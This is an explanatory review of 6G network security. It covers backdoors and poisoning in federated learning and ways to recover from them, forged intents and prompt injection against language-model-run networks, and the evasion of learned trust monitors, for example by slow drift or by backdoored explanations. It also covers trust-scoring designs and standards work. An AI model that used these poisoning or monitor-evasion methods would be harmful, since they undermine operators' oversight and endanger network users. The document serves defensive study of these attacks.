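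Backdoors can last because training on honest devices corrects only the behaviour that their data contradict. If the trigger appears in few honest devices' data, their updates hardly change the parameters behind it, as with the slowly corrected parameter in the worked example. Trimming does not necessarily prevent this. In *DOPA* (2025), a backdoor from a single device still worked up to 1,200 rounds later under a trimmed mean.

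*BackFed* (2025) reports that a higher server learning rate, which makes the model follow each round's average more closely, helped the model lose a backdoor once the attack stopped. But a higher rate also lets the backdoor take hold faster during the attack.

A backdoor may also be present before the shared training begins. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) reports that the market for pretrained xApp models is growing because many operators cannot afford to train their own. If all participants start from such a model, checking their updates will not reveal a backdoor that was already in it.

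### Removing a bad contribution

Once an operator identifies a malicious device, excluding it stops further damage but leaves the earlier damage in the model. *FedTrident* (2026) therefore also subtracts the device's past updates. This correction is exact for a single round. In the five-device example, the updates added up to −6. Subtracting the malicious device's −10 leaves 4, and dividing by the four honest devices gives the correct average of 1.0.

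The correction is no longer exact after further rounds, because honest devices have trained on the poisoned model. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, its best value is 10, and honest devices close a tenth of the gap each round. Clean training would take it to 1.0 in the first round and 1.9 in the second. The attack instead takes it to −1.2 in the first round, which is 2.2 too low. The server then excludes the attacker, and in the second round the honest devices send an update of 1.12, which brings the parameter to −0.08. If the server now adds back the missing 2.2, the result is 2.12, which is higher than 1.9 because the honest devices had already begun to repair the damage. This error tends to grow with each round, so FedTrident makes the correction as soon as it detects the attacker.

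Subtraction also requires the server to have kept each device's updates, which secure aggregation prevents by hiding them. Without secure aggregation, storage is the main obstacle. With 200 devices and a model of 100,000 four-byte parameters, the updates take 80 megabytes per round, or about 115 gigabytes a day at one round a minute. Saving only the shared model would take 0.6 gigabytes a day.

If the operator has saved earlier models, it can roll back to a version from before the attack, but it loses everything the model has learned since. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a way to recover some of that learning. The server goes back to a saved model and rebuilds the later rounds from stored updates, leaving out those from the malicious devices. It estimates the updates the honest devices would have sent for the corrected model, and requests real ones only at intervals and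 in the final rounds. The devices avoid most of the work of retraining, but the server has to store both models and updates.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps only a short window of the malicious devices' updates. It uses those updates and a substitute dataset to calculate changes that counteract the attack, then continues training with honest devices. On three standard datasets, the model recovered about as well as with complete retraining, in far fewer rounds, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

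All of these methods depend on identifying the right devices, and a rollback also depends on knowing when the attack began. The traffic logs in Kianpisheh and colleagues' system could help with both, because they record when a device first received suspicious traffic. The operator could return to the last model saved before that date, even if secure aggregation had hidden every update. The operator could then test the restored model on recorded floods of each known type, although this test might miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

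## Forged requests to an AI-run network: the intent injection study

An attacker who poisons a shared model has to wait for training to spread the damage. An attack could be quicker on a network that carries out written requests, because one forged request might change its settings directly. In *On Identifying Adversarial Intent Injection in AI-Native 6G Networks*, Chakraborty, Djukic and Kantarci, of the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs, looked for ways to detect such requests. Markovic (2026) described their results in September in *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks*.

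The requests are intents, which state the outcome someone wants and let software choose the settings. *AI Agent Communications in AI-Native 6G Network* (2026) describes a system in which users or other AI agents write intents in ordinary language and a language model configures the network without human intervention. One of the core network designs that 3GPP is still comparing would rely on intents throughout.

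### From a sentence to a setting

Suppose a hospital technician writes, "Give the hospital priority until eight tomorrow morning." The sentence leaves out most of the details a base station needs, such as which devices belong to the hospital and how much capacity they should get. *Large language models in 6G security* (2024) divides the work of supplying these details into five stages. The last column of the table adds a check an operator could place at each stage.

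| Stage | What happens to the hospital's request | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | The technician, or a program, submits it | May this sender ask for this? |
| Translation | A language model turns it into fields: a list of devices, three cells, 40 percent of capacity, an end time | Is every field present and valid? |
| Resolution | Software compares it with other intents | Is there enough capacity for all of them? |
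| Activation | Controllers change the settings | Is each setting within fixed limits? |
| Assurance | The network monitors the result | Does the hospital get the service it asked for? |

Translation can go wrong without an attacker. *Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (2026) points out that an invented parameter, a missing field or a non-standard name produces an invalid configuration. Software can catch most of these errors. A valid configuration that doesn't match the request is much harder to catch, for example when the model has picked the cells around the hospital's old building.

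The risk also depends on how much the model decides. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 139 lines of research, distinguishes models that select from prepared options, models that generate settings themselves, and systems in which rules or a solver calculate the answer. For example, a model restricted to three approved levels of hospital priority can pick the wrong level but cannot create another.

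A model that chooses from a prepared list may fail to detect that none of the options is suitable. Li and colleagues tested this with Jev, a decision model proposed as a faster replacement for large language models. When no available service contract fitted a request, Jev returned a request for new options in 45 of 48 cases. When no network path met the requirements, it flagged the problem in only 4 of 120. An operator that had tested Jev only on contracts would have greatly overestimated its ability to detect when no option is suitable.

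Surrounding software can make up for some of this. *Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration* (2026) reports 930 runs of a workflow that combines language models with validation. The workflow succeeded in 97 percent of cases with structured requests and 90 percent with ordinary language, and it rejected every infeasible request.

### Twenty attacks and their variants

Chakraborty and colleagues define adversarial intent injection as hiding malicious instructions among legitimate ones. In their scenario, the attacker uses a compromised API key (a secret code that identifies a program to the network) to submit intents that look like routine updates. The attacker doesn't have to fool a language model, because the requests are well formed and come from an accepted sender. Prompt injection, by contrast, hides instructions in seemingly legitimate input to redirect the model itself, and conventional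 input checks have trouble detecting it, according to *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026).

The researchers built a dataset of 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. They wrote 20 attacks and made nine variants of each. One variant discarded the same traffic as the original rule but kept a less complete log. To imitate unclear cases, they relabelled 40 malicious intents as harmless and 90 harmless ones as malicious. If the originals count along with their variants, the dataset had 200 attacks, and 250 intents were labelled malicious after the relabelling. More than a third of those 250 were originally harmless, so a detector could score well partly by flagging requests that nobody wrote as attacks.

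A simple filter with 88 suspicious terms found only about 10 percent of the malicious intents, although 96 percent of the intents it flagged were labelled malicious. The attacks therefore contained few obviously suspicious words, and the researchers looked for signs in the timing instead. They made four versions of the data, in which malicious requests arrived at a fixed average rate, at random, faster and faster, or more and more slowly. Their two detectors examined runs of up to six consecutive requests and flagged suspicious runs for a person to review.

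| Detector | Malicious cases or runs caught |
|---|---|
| Earlier method, one request at a time | Roughly 50 to 60% |
| Trained on examples labelled safe or malicious | About 75 to 96%, depending on the timing |
| Trained only on normal activity | The most of any method in three timing patterns, but about two thirds at a fixed pace |

The comparison makes the new detectors look somewhat better than they are, because flagging a run of six requests is easier than identifying the malicious one. The reviewer still has to find that request within the run.

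Markovic gives no false-alarm rate for either detector, and the catch rates mean little without one. If 250 of 1,100 requests are malicious and arrive at random, about 79 percent of runs of six requests contain at least one malicious request. A detector that flagged everything would catch every malicious run, and about four in five of its alarms would be correct. As with the search for hijacked devices, false alarms would be a bigger problem on a real network, where malicious requests are rarer. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, and a detector caught 90 percent of the malicious runs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

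### What homemade data can show

Data that researchers make themselves can support a comparison between methods, so it is reasonable to conclude from this study that a sequence of requests can contain evidence that a single request lacks. But the experiments covered only detection, so they do not show whether a forged intent would get past a network's other checks or how much damage it would do.

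They also cannot show how real attackers time their requests. The researchers chose the four patterns and built the detectors to look for patterns. An attacker who needed only one forged request would leave no sequence for the detectors to find.

If nine variants of an attack are in the training data and the tenth is in the test, the detector only has to recognise a paraphrase. A fairer test would keep all ten variants of some attacks out of training. *NetInspector* (2026) describes a similar weakness in older datasets for intent-based networks, whose rigid templates let models learn surface patterns. Its own benchmark changes the order of clauses and adds cases that a model can solve only by working out which group of devices contains another.

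An operator could measure false alarms without attack data by running the detector on a month of its own genuine intents. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) proposes a suitable place for such a detector, after an intent passes validation and before it takes effect.

### Small changes to an antenna's input

Language models can also work much closer to the radio, with measurements as input instead of requests. Port-LLM is a model for a fluid antenna, which can shift its active point between many positions, called ports. It uses recent samples of the radio channel to predict which port the antenna should use. *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (Bui, Trinh and Kim, 2025) tested Port-LLM against an attacker who made small, calculated changes to those samples.

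Without an attack, the model's accuracy settled at around 95 percent. The attack had little effect at first, but accuracy fell steadily from the second attack period onwards as the attacker refined the changes. Bui and colleagues plot this decline but do not give its size. Their attacker could also see the model's loss, a measure of its error, which an outsider with a transmitter could not normally see.

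They then trained the model with a defence that kept generating simulated attacks and adjusting to them. Accuracy stayed stable, but training took longer, and they warn that the defence could need more computing power and energy than edge devices can supply. A filter for suspicious wording would not have caught the attack, because it contained no words. The interference detector has much the same weakness, even though it is a very different type of model.

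### Deceived, over-permitted or mistaken

Suppose that by morning the hospital has taken all the capacity of a nearby cell and its neighbours cannot make calls. The same outage could have three quite different causes:

- The agent was deceived. A forged request said that the hospital needed the whole cell, and the agent carried it out correctly.
- The agent had too much permission. The request was genuine, but nobody had limited how much capacity the hospital's agent could take from other users.
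- The agent misjudged its task. It took "priority" to mean exclusive use.

An operator needs to know which of these happened because the remedies differ. Better authentication might have stopped the forged request, but it would have accepted the technician's genuine one. *Enabling AutoML for Zero-Touch Network Security* (2025) recommends that the sender and receiver of an intent verify each other's identity. A stolen key defeats that check if the network requires only the key. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026), which describes the EU project MARE, therefore also calls for multi-factor authentication and a log that ties every intent to a verified person or program. The log would also help with honest mistakes, which the project lists as a threat alongside forged intents.

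Rules that are reasonable individually can combine to give the wrong permissions. *NetInspector*'s benchmark includes requests that grant access to a specific group even though a rule blocks the larger group it belongs to. If the network gives the more specific request precedence, the sender gets around the block without breaking into anything.

Li and colleagues' tests of Jev give some idea of how common misjudgement is. The model filled in a service contract without errors in 92 percent of cases with four fields, but in only 58 percent with eight. Given contradictory reports about the network, it chose the right action in 50 of 120 cases where the contradiction was unresolved, and in only 11 of 120 where newer evidence had settled it. Stricter permissions would not have improved these decisions, but they would have limited the damage.

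Tests on general-purpose agents provide some evidence of how well software can sort requests. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compares detectors that label requests as harmless, out of scope, abusive or malicious. When the detectors only had to separate malicious requests from the rest, one that was given just the request had an F1 score of 41 percent. Adding a profile of the agent's purpose raised the score to 72 percent. This makes sense, because a command to reroute traffic is normal for a routing agent but would be alarming for a billing assistant. Even with a score of 72 percent, the detector would miss 28 percent of malicious requests if missed attacks and false alarms were equally common.

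### When agents pass errors on

*Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (Gaba, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which separate agents for planning, security, energy and network slices share a memory that all of them can read and change. If one agent accepts the forged hospital request, it may record in this memory that the cell is reserved. A planning agent would read this as a fact, with no sign that it began as a request, and move other users off the cell. The energy agent might then plan around the new traffic. Unlike the applications that undid each other's work, these agents would act consistently with one another, so a tool that looks for conflicts would find none.

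A second agent that reviews the first agent's decisions is a weak safeguard if both run on the same model, because the same input could fool both. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* warns that a flaw in a model shared by all agents is a flaw in the entire network.

A request's meaning can also change as one agent passes it to the next. *Intent Security* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document, not a finished standard), discusses this drift along with the need to establish where an intent came from and whether anyone has altered it. If each handover preserved the meaning 98 percent of the time and errors were independent, about one request in ten would have changed after five handovers. The network could reduce this drift by sending the signed original with every restatement, so the last agent could compare the two.

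Gaba and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence from 6G is limited and that they partly extrapolate from research on other agents. No experiment in their survey shows how often an error would spread this way on a working network.

### Checks that fit into a second

In the radio tests that Li and colleagues analysed, interpreting a request took a median of 0.29 to 2.35 seconds, depending on the model, so this step alone could use up the one second an xApp is allowed. Passing the resulting policy to the near-real-time RIC took 15 to 19 milliseconds, and sending the command to the base station took about 3 milliseconds. None of the seven models they compared on the largest set of cells responded within 100 milliseconds. Five responded within a second at least 99 percent of the time, while the slowest never did.

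Those figures are for requests that did not have to wait in a queue. The load on a model is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda\, S}{c}$$

where λ is the number of requests per second, S the average time each one occupies the model, and c the number it can handle at once. If ρ is above 1, the queue keeps growing. Li and colleagues gave a transport network 10 seconds to complete each request. With a decision time of half a second, it met this limit for all 300 isolated requests. At five requests a second, ρ was 2.5, and it met the limit for none. The median request took almost four minutes. An attacker with a stolen key could therefore do harm with requests that the network would eventually reject, simply by filling the queue. MARE's designers recommend rate limits, which would help here.

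Of the 139 lines of work in the review, 50 claimed that their system fitted a control loop or time budget, but only 4 of those backed the claim with a matching measurement.

The time available largely determines which safeguards an operator can use:

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it can miss | Suitable for a loop of under a second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for every proposed setting | Settings outside written limits, whoever asked for them | Harmful settings within the limits | Yes, less than a millisecond in Li and colleagues' tests |
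| Least privilege (only the permissions an agent's job requires) | Changes outside the agent's job | Misuse of permissions the job requires | Yes, if the check is a simple lookup |
| Simulation before execution | Side effects that no rule covers | Anything the simulator leaves out | Only with a very simple simulator |
| Human approval | Requests that make no sense to someone who knows the site | Forgeries that look routine | No |

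Fixed rules did very well where engineers could write down all the conditions. In an access task with 64 requirements, Jev made the right decision in 47 of 120 cases, while a complete set of rules did so in all 120. But the rules have to check requests together. If a cell has 100 blocks of capacity and no customer may reserve more than 50, a hospital, a fire station and a stadium could each request 40. Rules that check each request separately would approve all three, leaving the cell 20 blocks short. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in rules that checked each step separately when several steps drew on a shared quota.

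Simulation can be fast if it predicts very little. The latency model in Nagib and colleagues' slicing system checks a proposed allocation ten times a second, but it would not detect that a change had cut off a neighbouring cell. Observing the actual result takes longer: Li and colleagues' figures imply that carrying out and confirming a change took about 0.6 seconds on a ring of eight routers and 1.7 seconds for software on edge servers. *Bridging High-Level Intent and Network Execution* (2026) proposes comparing actual traffic with the original intent. That check therefore belongs in a slower loop that can reverse a bad change.

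A person who spent 30 seconds on each request could review 960 in an eight-hour shift. At two requests a second, the network would need 60 reviewers working at once, and they would probably soon approve most requests without much thought.

The slower safeguards are more useful if they apply to a range of settings instead of each change. An engineer could approve giving the hospital between 20 and 50 percent of capacity in three named cells until eight in the morning. A simulator could test the extremes of that range beforehand. An xApp would then adjust the share every second, fixed rules would keep it inside the range, and the language model would not be part of the fast loop. Gaba and colleagues describe a similar division between fast loops near the device and slower ones that coordinate and validate. The language model's delay may then matter little. In the radio tests, models that were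 too slow for the near-real-time loop did not measurably worsen users' service.

A forged request could still push the hospital's share from 20 to 50 percent, so the neighbours must be able to tolerate any share within the allowed range. The operator also has to decide what happens when a check does not finish in time. Keeping the current settings is usually the safest choice, but it could leave a real emergency waiting behind a flood of forged requests. The hospital would need a separate queue, or an emergency setting that an engineer had approved in advance and staff could switch on without a language model.

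## Measuring trust while the network runs: the SAFE-6G and ROBUST-6G designs

Fixed rules limit the harm a deceived agent can do, but the operator still has to decide whether to keep relying on it. Two EU-funded research projects, SAFE-6G and ROBUST-6G, are designing ways to base such decisions on evidence from the running network.

Trusting a component means relying on it, with good reason, for a stated task. An operator may have good reason to let a model forecast the load in a suburb, but not to let the same model switch off cells around a hospital. Authentication is not enough to justify trust, because it only shows who sent something, and an xApp with a valid certificate may have learned from poisoned data. A good test result is not enough either, because it applies to one version of a model under the test conditions. The spectrogram detector, for example, was 98 percent accurate until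 another application altered its input.

SAFE-6G uses the word "trust" differently. García, Anaya and colleagues (2024), in *Overall SAFE-6G Framework and Reference Architecture Design*, define it as a user's attitude towards the network, and trustworthiness as the property of the network that creates this attitude. They write that trust improves when an explanation fits the user's idea of a proper decision. This could happen even if the user's idea was wrong, so trust could rise without the network becoming more trustworthy.

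### From a chat message to a trust score

A SAFE-6G user types a request to a chatbot, such as "Upgrade my security". Software assigns each sentence to one of five trust functions, which assess different aspects of the network:

| Trust function | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the network prevents dangerous operations and isolates the user's cloud resources from outsiders |
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access and cyberattacks |
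| Privacy | Compliance with privacy law and with the user's own preferences |
| Resilience | The ability to withstand and recover from failures and attacks |
| Reliability | Whether the service runs normally, without anomalies or lapses in quality |

None of the five is specifically about whether a model has learned the right thing. A poisoned traffic classifier might lower the reliability score, but probably only after users' service had worsened. A separate part of the design trains the models and checks their accuracy.

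A coordinator turns the request into a provisional level of trustworthiness and gives each function a target from 0 to 100. One suggested input is the number of sentences about each function. By that measure, privacy would seem four times as important as resilience to a user who wrote four sentences about privacy and one about resilience, even if that user needed resilience for an intensive care ward.

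Each function then calculates what it can achieve with the resources available. If the privacy target is 90 and only 70 is possible, the function gets as close as it can. The coordinator combines these results with past decisions and current measurements into a calibrated level, which the chatbot reports to the user. An explanation component is meant to identify what the network would have to change to reach the target.

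The functions keep measuring trust while the service runs. If the trust level falls, they can tighten security settings, move resources or isolate suspicious traffic. In a network that learns, the operator would also want the functions to stop the learning and fall back to a conventional method.

Much of this had not been implemented in November 2024, the date of the design. García and colleagues wrote that the methods for calculating the calibrated level still "should be defined", and they planned trials with metaverse applications on a test platform in Athens.

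In an earlier European design, described in *Enabling Hexa-X 6G Vision* (2024), a function uses thresholds to sort services into levels of trust. The paper acknowledges that such indicators are much vaguer than ordinary performance figures. *Knowledge Graph-Based approach for Sustainable 6G End-to-End System Design* (2025) rates the function's maturity at 4 to 5 on a nine-step scale, which means tests in a laboratory or a realistic environment, and reports that it took about 2.74 seconds from a request to the final trust computation. An xApp that acted every 10 milliseconds could make more than 270 decisions in that time, so the score could help to choose a service but would arrive too late to stop an individual bad command.

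### When the average hides a collapse

The European industry association 6G-IA gives SAFE-6G's formula for the overall level in a white paper on 6G security. It is a weighted average of the scores s from the five functions:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\, s_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j = 1$$

Suppose all five scores are 95 and the operator requires a level of at least 75. A fault then disables the backup links, and the resilience score falls to 10. The table compares the weighted average with the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight, and the minimum, which takes the lowest score.

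| Rule | Before the fault | After the fault, equal weights | After the fault, resilience weighted 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 95 | 78 | 90.75 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 95 | 61 | 85 |
| Minimum | 95 | 10 | 10 |

With equal weights, the average would still be 76 if resilience fell to zero, so the failure of a single function could never trigger an alarm. A high privacy score can offset a low resilience score in the average, even though excellent privacy does not repair a broken link. An alarm based on the geometric mean would detect the fault with equal weights but miss it if resilience had a small weight. This is a concern for SAFE-6G because its designers are considering weights that change with circumstances.

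Using the minimum score detects the fault regardless of the weights, but it is also more sensitive to errors. If each score has an independent 2 percent chance of being falsely low, the minimum is falsely low in almost 10 percent of checks. An attacker could also force the network into fallback by lowering just one score.

An operator could instead set a minimum for each score and use the average only to compare services that meet every minimum. With a minimum of 60, the network in the example would fail immediately. Requiring two low readings in a row would remove many false alarms but slow the response. The minimums should depend on the task, since interruptions are less acceptable during remote surgery than during a film.

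No rule for combining scores can correct an outdated score. If the resilience score came from a test last month, it would still be 95 after the fault.

### How ROBUST-6G protects distributed learning

*ROBUST-6G* (Siniarski, Sandeepa and Liyanage, 2024) concentrates on the learning itself. It describes a security system that observes the network, decides on a response and carries it out automatically. The system saves each new configuration so the network can return to an earlier one. A console shows people why an AI agent made a decision and lets them intervene.

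The project plans to train models without a central server. Perin and colleagues describe how each node first trains on its own data and then moves part of the way towards its neighbours' models:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,z + \rho\,A$$

Here z is the node's own model after training, A is a combination of its neighbours' models, and ρ is the weight given to A. Suppose a parameter in the node's own model is 1.0 and ρ is 0.3. If the neighbours' combined value is 0.9, the result is 0.97. If attackers have pushed the combined value to −10, the result is −2.3, even though the node's own value has 70 percent of the weight. A therefore has to be computed in a way that withstands false updates, for example with a median or a trimmed mean.

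Perin and colleagues suggest giving neighbours different weights in A, depending on how reliable they have been, how uncertain their updates are and whether their explanations match the node's own observations. They also suggest considering energy and computing resources. An operator should keep these separate from trust, because a low battery doesn't indicate that a node is dishonest.

In its white paper, 6G-IA describes another source of evidence in ROBUST-6G, the physical "fingerprint" of a device's radio signal, and argues that an attacker who has compromised the software cannot copy it. The fingerprint would help against an impostor with different hardware, but it would not expose a hijacked phone, because the malicious software would transmit through the phone's own radio.

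### What an explanation can show

ROBUST-6G relies heavily on explanations of individual decisions. A common method gives each input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the result. If an intrusion detector flags a connection, the attributions might show that the packet rate contributed most and the destination very little. The network could then limit the packet rate instead of blocking the device.

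An explanation identifies what influenced a decision, but Perin and colleagues point out that it does not show that the decision is dependable. A detector might wrongly flag a new medical device because of its packet rate, and an explanation citing that rate would still be accurate. The researchers therefore want each explanation to come with a measure of confidence, based, for example, on how closely the input resembles the training data. The system could then pass unfamiliar cases to a person.

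Attributions might also reveal drift. For example, an interference detector that normally relies mostly on the signal-to-noise ratio might, over several weeks, come to rely mostly on the modulation and coding scheme. That change would be a reason to investigate even if the detector's accuracy had not yet fallen. Perin and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, along with the idea that unusual attributions could expose an attack on the explanation software itself.

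Such attacks are possible because common explanation methods are not designed to resist manipulation. An attacker can craft an input that changes the explanation without changing the decision. A backdoor can also make the software produce a harmless-looking explanation exactly when the model misbehaves.

Siniarski and colleagues also hoped to use explanations to counter poisoning, by finding the training examples that most influence a model. Their 2024 paper describes plans for this work, for a framework to evaluate models' trustworthiness, and for a simulator and testbed to compare ways of combining updates.

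### Evidence that expires

Explanations are one of five kinds of evidence an operator could use. Each kind proves something different, and any of them can become outdated as the model keeps learning.

| Evidence | What it can prove | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software or model is running | Still valid for unchanged code, but not for the new parameters |
| Signed model history | Which versions and updates the system recorded, and in what order | Valid if the system adds a signed entry for each update |
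| Explanation | At best, which inputs influenced one decision | Applies only to the version that made the decision |
| Behaviour monitoring | What the component has done so far | Monitoring can continue, but the old record is weaker evidence |
| Trial in a digital twin | How one version performed in a simulated copy of the network | Needs repeating |

Operators can repeat attestation while software runs. 6G-IA describes a project called NATWORK that adds a process to keep comparing a program's machine instructions with an approved baseline, which can detect injected code. In a learning model, however, the code may stay the same while the parameters change, so the check would still pass after poisoning. A check on the parameters would fail after every legitimate update until someone approved the new version. A model that updates every 15 minutes goes through 96 versions a day, and each would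 need its own approval.

A signed history can connect the model's versions. Each entry would identify the previous version, the training data, the training program and the resulting model. If the operator also kept the data and any random choices made during training, an auditor could repeat an update and check whether it produces the recorded model, but not whether the data were true.

A Spanish project has tested part of this idea. Kahvazadeh, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Final report on AI for the 6G DAWN AE/MS/DE*, used a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to store the reputations of 50 simulated participants in federated learning. Calculating the scores took 6.7 seconds on average and up to about 10. But the participants' errors were calculated outside the blockchain and entered through a mock interface, so the test measured the blockchain's speed, not its ability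 to identify attackers. If participants could report their own errors, a dishonest one could earn a good reputation by understating them.

The system selects the 90 percent of participants with the best scores. With 50 participants, it would exclude five even if all were honest. If 15 of the 50 were attackers, it would keep at least ten of them.

*Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows signed evidence while two participants train a model. The evidence does not yet affect who can take part or how much each update counts. The next step is to attach the evidence to individual training rounds, so that it would at least refer to the right version.

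Behaviour monitoring works without knowing the parameters. 6G-IA gives the example of iTrust6G, which calculates a device's trust level from signs such as unusual locations or patterns of use, and can refuse access even if the device's credentials are valid. But a change in a learning model's behaviour is hard to interpret. If a power-saving application starts switching cells off an hour earlier, it may have learned that people now go home sooner, or someone may have poisoned its data.

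A digital twin lets an operator try a change before making it on the real network. The white paper describes two projects that use twins for this, HORSE and 6GCLOUD. The twin in 6GCLOUD keeps receiving live data so that it stays similar to the network, and it tests several possible changes against set thresholds. If an attacker falsifies the live data, the twin will no longer match the real network.

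Trials also take time, so their results can go out of date as quickly as the sandbox profiles of applications. The operator could keep a tested version in service while a copy learns in the background, and replace the live version only when the copy passes. This would work for changes that happen over weeks or months, but the live model would adapt slowly to a sudden change.

### A trust score that learns

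An operator could let the network learn rules for trust instead of setting them by hand. *A Trust-By-Learning Framework for Secure 6G Wireless Networks* (Munir, Proddatoori and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with three stages. First, generative models create false radio measurements that resemble real ones. The system then estimates how much to trust the measurements. Finally, it uses that estimate in reinforcement learning to select which service requests a base station should accept.

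The estimate uses Dempster-Shafer evidence theory, which can leave part of a judgement undecided. Suppose the evidence assigns 0.6 to a measurement being genuine and 0.1 to it being false, and leaves 0.3 undecided. The belief that the measurement is genuine is then 0.6, and the plausibility is 0.9, because only 0.1 counts against it. The difference between the two, 0.3, is the uncertainty.

Munir and colleagues define the trust score as

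$$\Upsilon = \frac{M(x')}{M(x)} \times \frac{1}{Pl(x)} \times \text{CQI}$$

where M(x) is the belief in the original measurements, M(x′) the belief in the generated ones and Pl(x) the plausibility, which they treat as a measure of uncertainty. CQI is the channel quality indicator, which goes up to 15. If the ratio of beliefs is 0.9, the plausibility 0.75 and the CQI 10, the score is 12.

Under this formula, a phone with the same evidence but a CQI of 5 would score only 6, although a weak signal does not make a phone less trustworthy. CQI is also one of the measurements that the simulated attacks falsify, so an attacker could raise the score by reporting a higher CQI. Because the score rises with the belief in the generated measurements, a more convincing forgery would also score higher.

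The researchers used an open 5G dataset with sessions of Amazon, Netflix and file downloads. The paper's abstract reports trust scores of 0.972 for Amazon, 0.922 for downloads and 0.892 for Netflix. In the results, these scores are the generated data's mutual information, which is how much one radio measurement reveals about another. The original download data had a value of 1.149.

An attacker could therefore use generative models to imitate relationships between radio measurements quite well. The paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the defence. It reports that the reward during training settled at about 1,460 for downloads and 1,047 for Netflix. But CQI is a factor in that reward, so part of the difference may reflect better reception.

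### Who monitors the monitor

A learned trust monitor is another model, so an attacker can deceive it or poison its training data, and it can drift. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an application uses 20 percent more capacity than in the previous week. An attacker who raises that use by 5 percent a week can more than double it in 15 weeks without an alarm, because the monitor learns to accept each increase as normal.

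A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 10 percent of attacks independently, together they miss only 1 percent. If both read the same altered database, they may miss the same 10 percent. An operator should give the second monitor data from another source, such as the base station's own measurements of a phone's signal.

The operator could also freeze the monitor and test it regularly with known faults. If it caught all of 300 randomly chosen test faults, the operator could be about 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent of faults of that kind. The tests would have to include slow attacks and new ones, and the result would be weaker evidence that the monitor could catch an attacker who knew how the tests worked. A frozen monitor will eventually need an update, but the operator can test the new version first.

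NATWORK, another project in 6G-IA's white paper, protects the AI that plans its defences by running it in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, and checking the AI's instructions as they execute. This makes the AI harder to tamper with, but false measurements could still mislead it.

If the monitor can only restrict an application or switch to a conventional method, a missed attack leaves the network no worse protected than it would be without the monitor, as long as nobody has relaxed the other safeguards. However, an attacker could use false alarms to lock out honest devices. iTrust6G combines several kinds of data to make such lockouts harder, and it logs the reasons for each refusal so that an operator can reverse a mistake.

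Adding more learned monitors would only raise the same question. The last check should therefore be simple enough for a person to inspect in full, such as a rule that keeps certain cells on during busy hours. Such a rule cannot show whether a model has learned the right thing, but it works the same way after every update.

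## Who must vouch for a model that keeps changing: 3GPP, O-RAN, ETSI and the EU AI Act

A rule that a person can inspect limits what a learning model can do, but it does not determine who is responsible for the model. Responsibility is harder to assign when the model keeps changing after its developer delivers it.

In a hypothetical case set in 2031, an operator in the EU buys a power-saving rApp that switches off a cell when demand falls below 30 blocks of capacity. Every night the rApp adjusts this threshold using the day's measurements. One day, hijacked phones report less waiting data than they have, so a cell near a clinic looks quieter than it is, and the nightly update raises the threshold to 35. The next evening the rApp switches the cell off, a neighbouring cell overloads and an emergency call fails.

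Before that evening, somebody could have tested the new version of the model, signed it and recorded the data it had learned from. Somebody should also answer for the failed call. 3GPP, the O-RAN Alliance, the European standards body ETSI and the EU each cover some of these responsibilities.

### A poisoning study without requirements

3GPP's description of the 5G radio network, *38.300*, requires a model to be trained, validated and tested before deployment. The vendor's original model would meet this rule if it passed its tests. But the nightly update comes after deployment, and the rule does not require a new test or name the company that should run one.

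3GPP's security group, SA3, considered poisoned data in a study of AI in 5G base stations that began in June 2022. The November 2022 draft, 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), covers power saving, load balancing and handovers. SA3 recognised that phones supply some of the data, so an attacker who controls phones can influence the model and gain a "control knob" for the network's energy use, load and handovers. The draft lists outages, denial of service and poor performance as possible results.

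However, the draft lists only "N/A" under potential security requirements. A note explains that the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm and that one task could have several, so SA3 left countermeasures to whoever builds the model. The draft also assumes that attackers may be unable to tell whether an attack is working. This is too optimistic for power saving, because anyone with a phone nearby can tell when a cell has stopped transmitting.

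The report has been under change control, a status 3GPP gives to approved documents, since June 2023. But like 3GPP's other studies, it is not binding.

### Three attempts to add AI to the 6G security study

SA3 divides its study of 6G security into areas, and companies brought proposals for an area on AI to three meetings between October 2025 and February 2026.

Huawei, its chip subsidiary HiSilicon and Lenovo made the first of these proposals. Their revised text, *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (2025), would have had SA3 identify threats to and from AI, authenticate AI components and protect AI services that the core network offers to applications. When other companies asked whether SA3 would study a model's internals, the three said no and added a note that the design and security of algorithms are outside 3GPP's scope.

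In November, Orange objected that AI's place in 6G was still unclear, and Vodafone agreed, according to the meeting record from 3GPP (2025). SA3 "noted" the proposal, meaning it acknowledged the text without approving it.

By February 2026, 14 organisations, including Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei, had agreed on a merged text, *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026). Under this text, SA3 would study the security and privacy of whatever AI mechanisms the architecture groups defined. It was much vaguer, with no list of threats or requirements, and it no longer included the note about algorithms. 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026) records that SA3 noted this version too, along with a proposal to protect the framework a 6G network would use to handle data.

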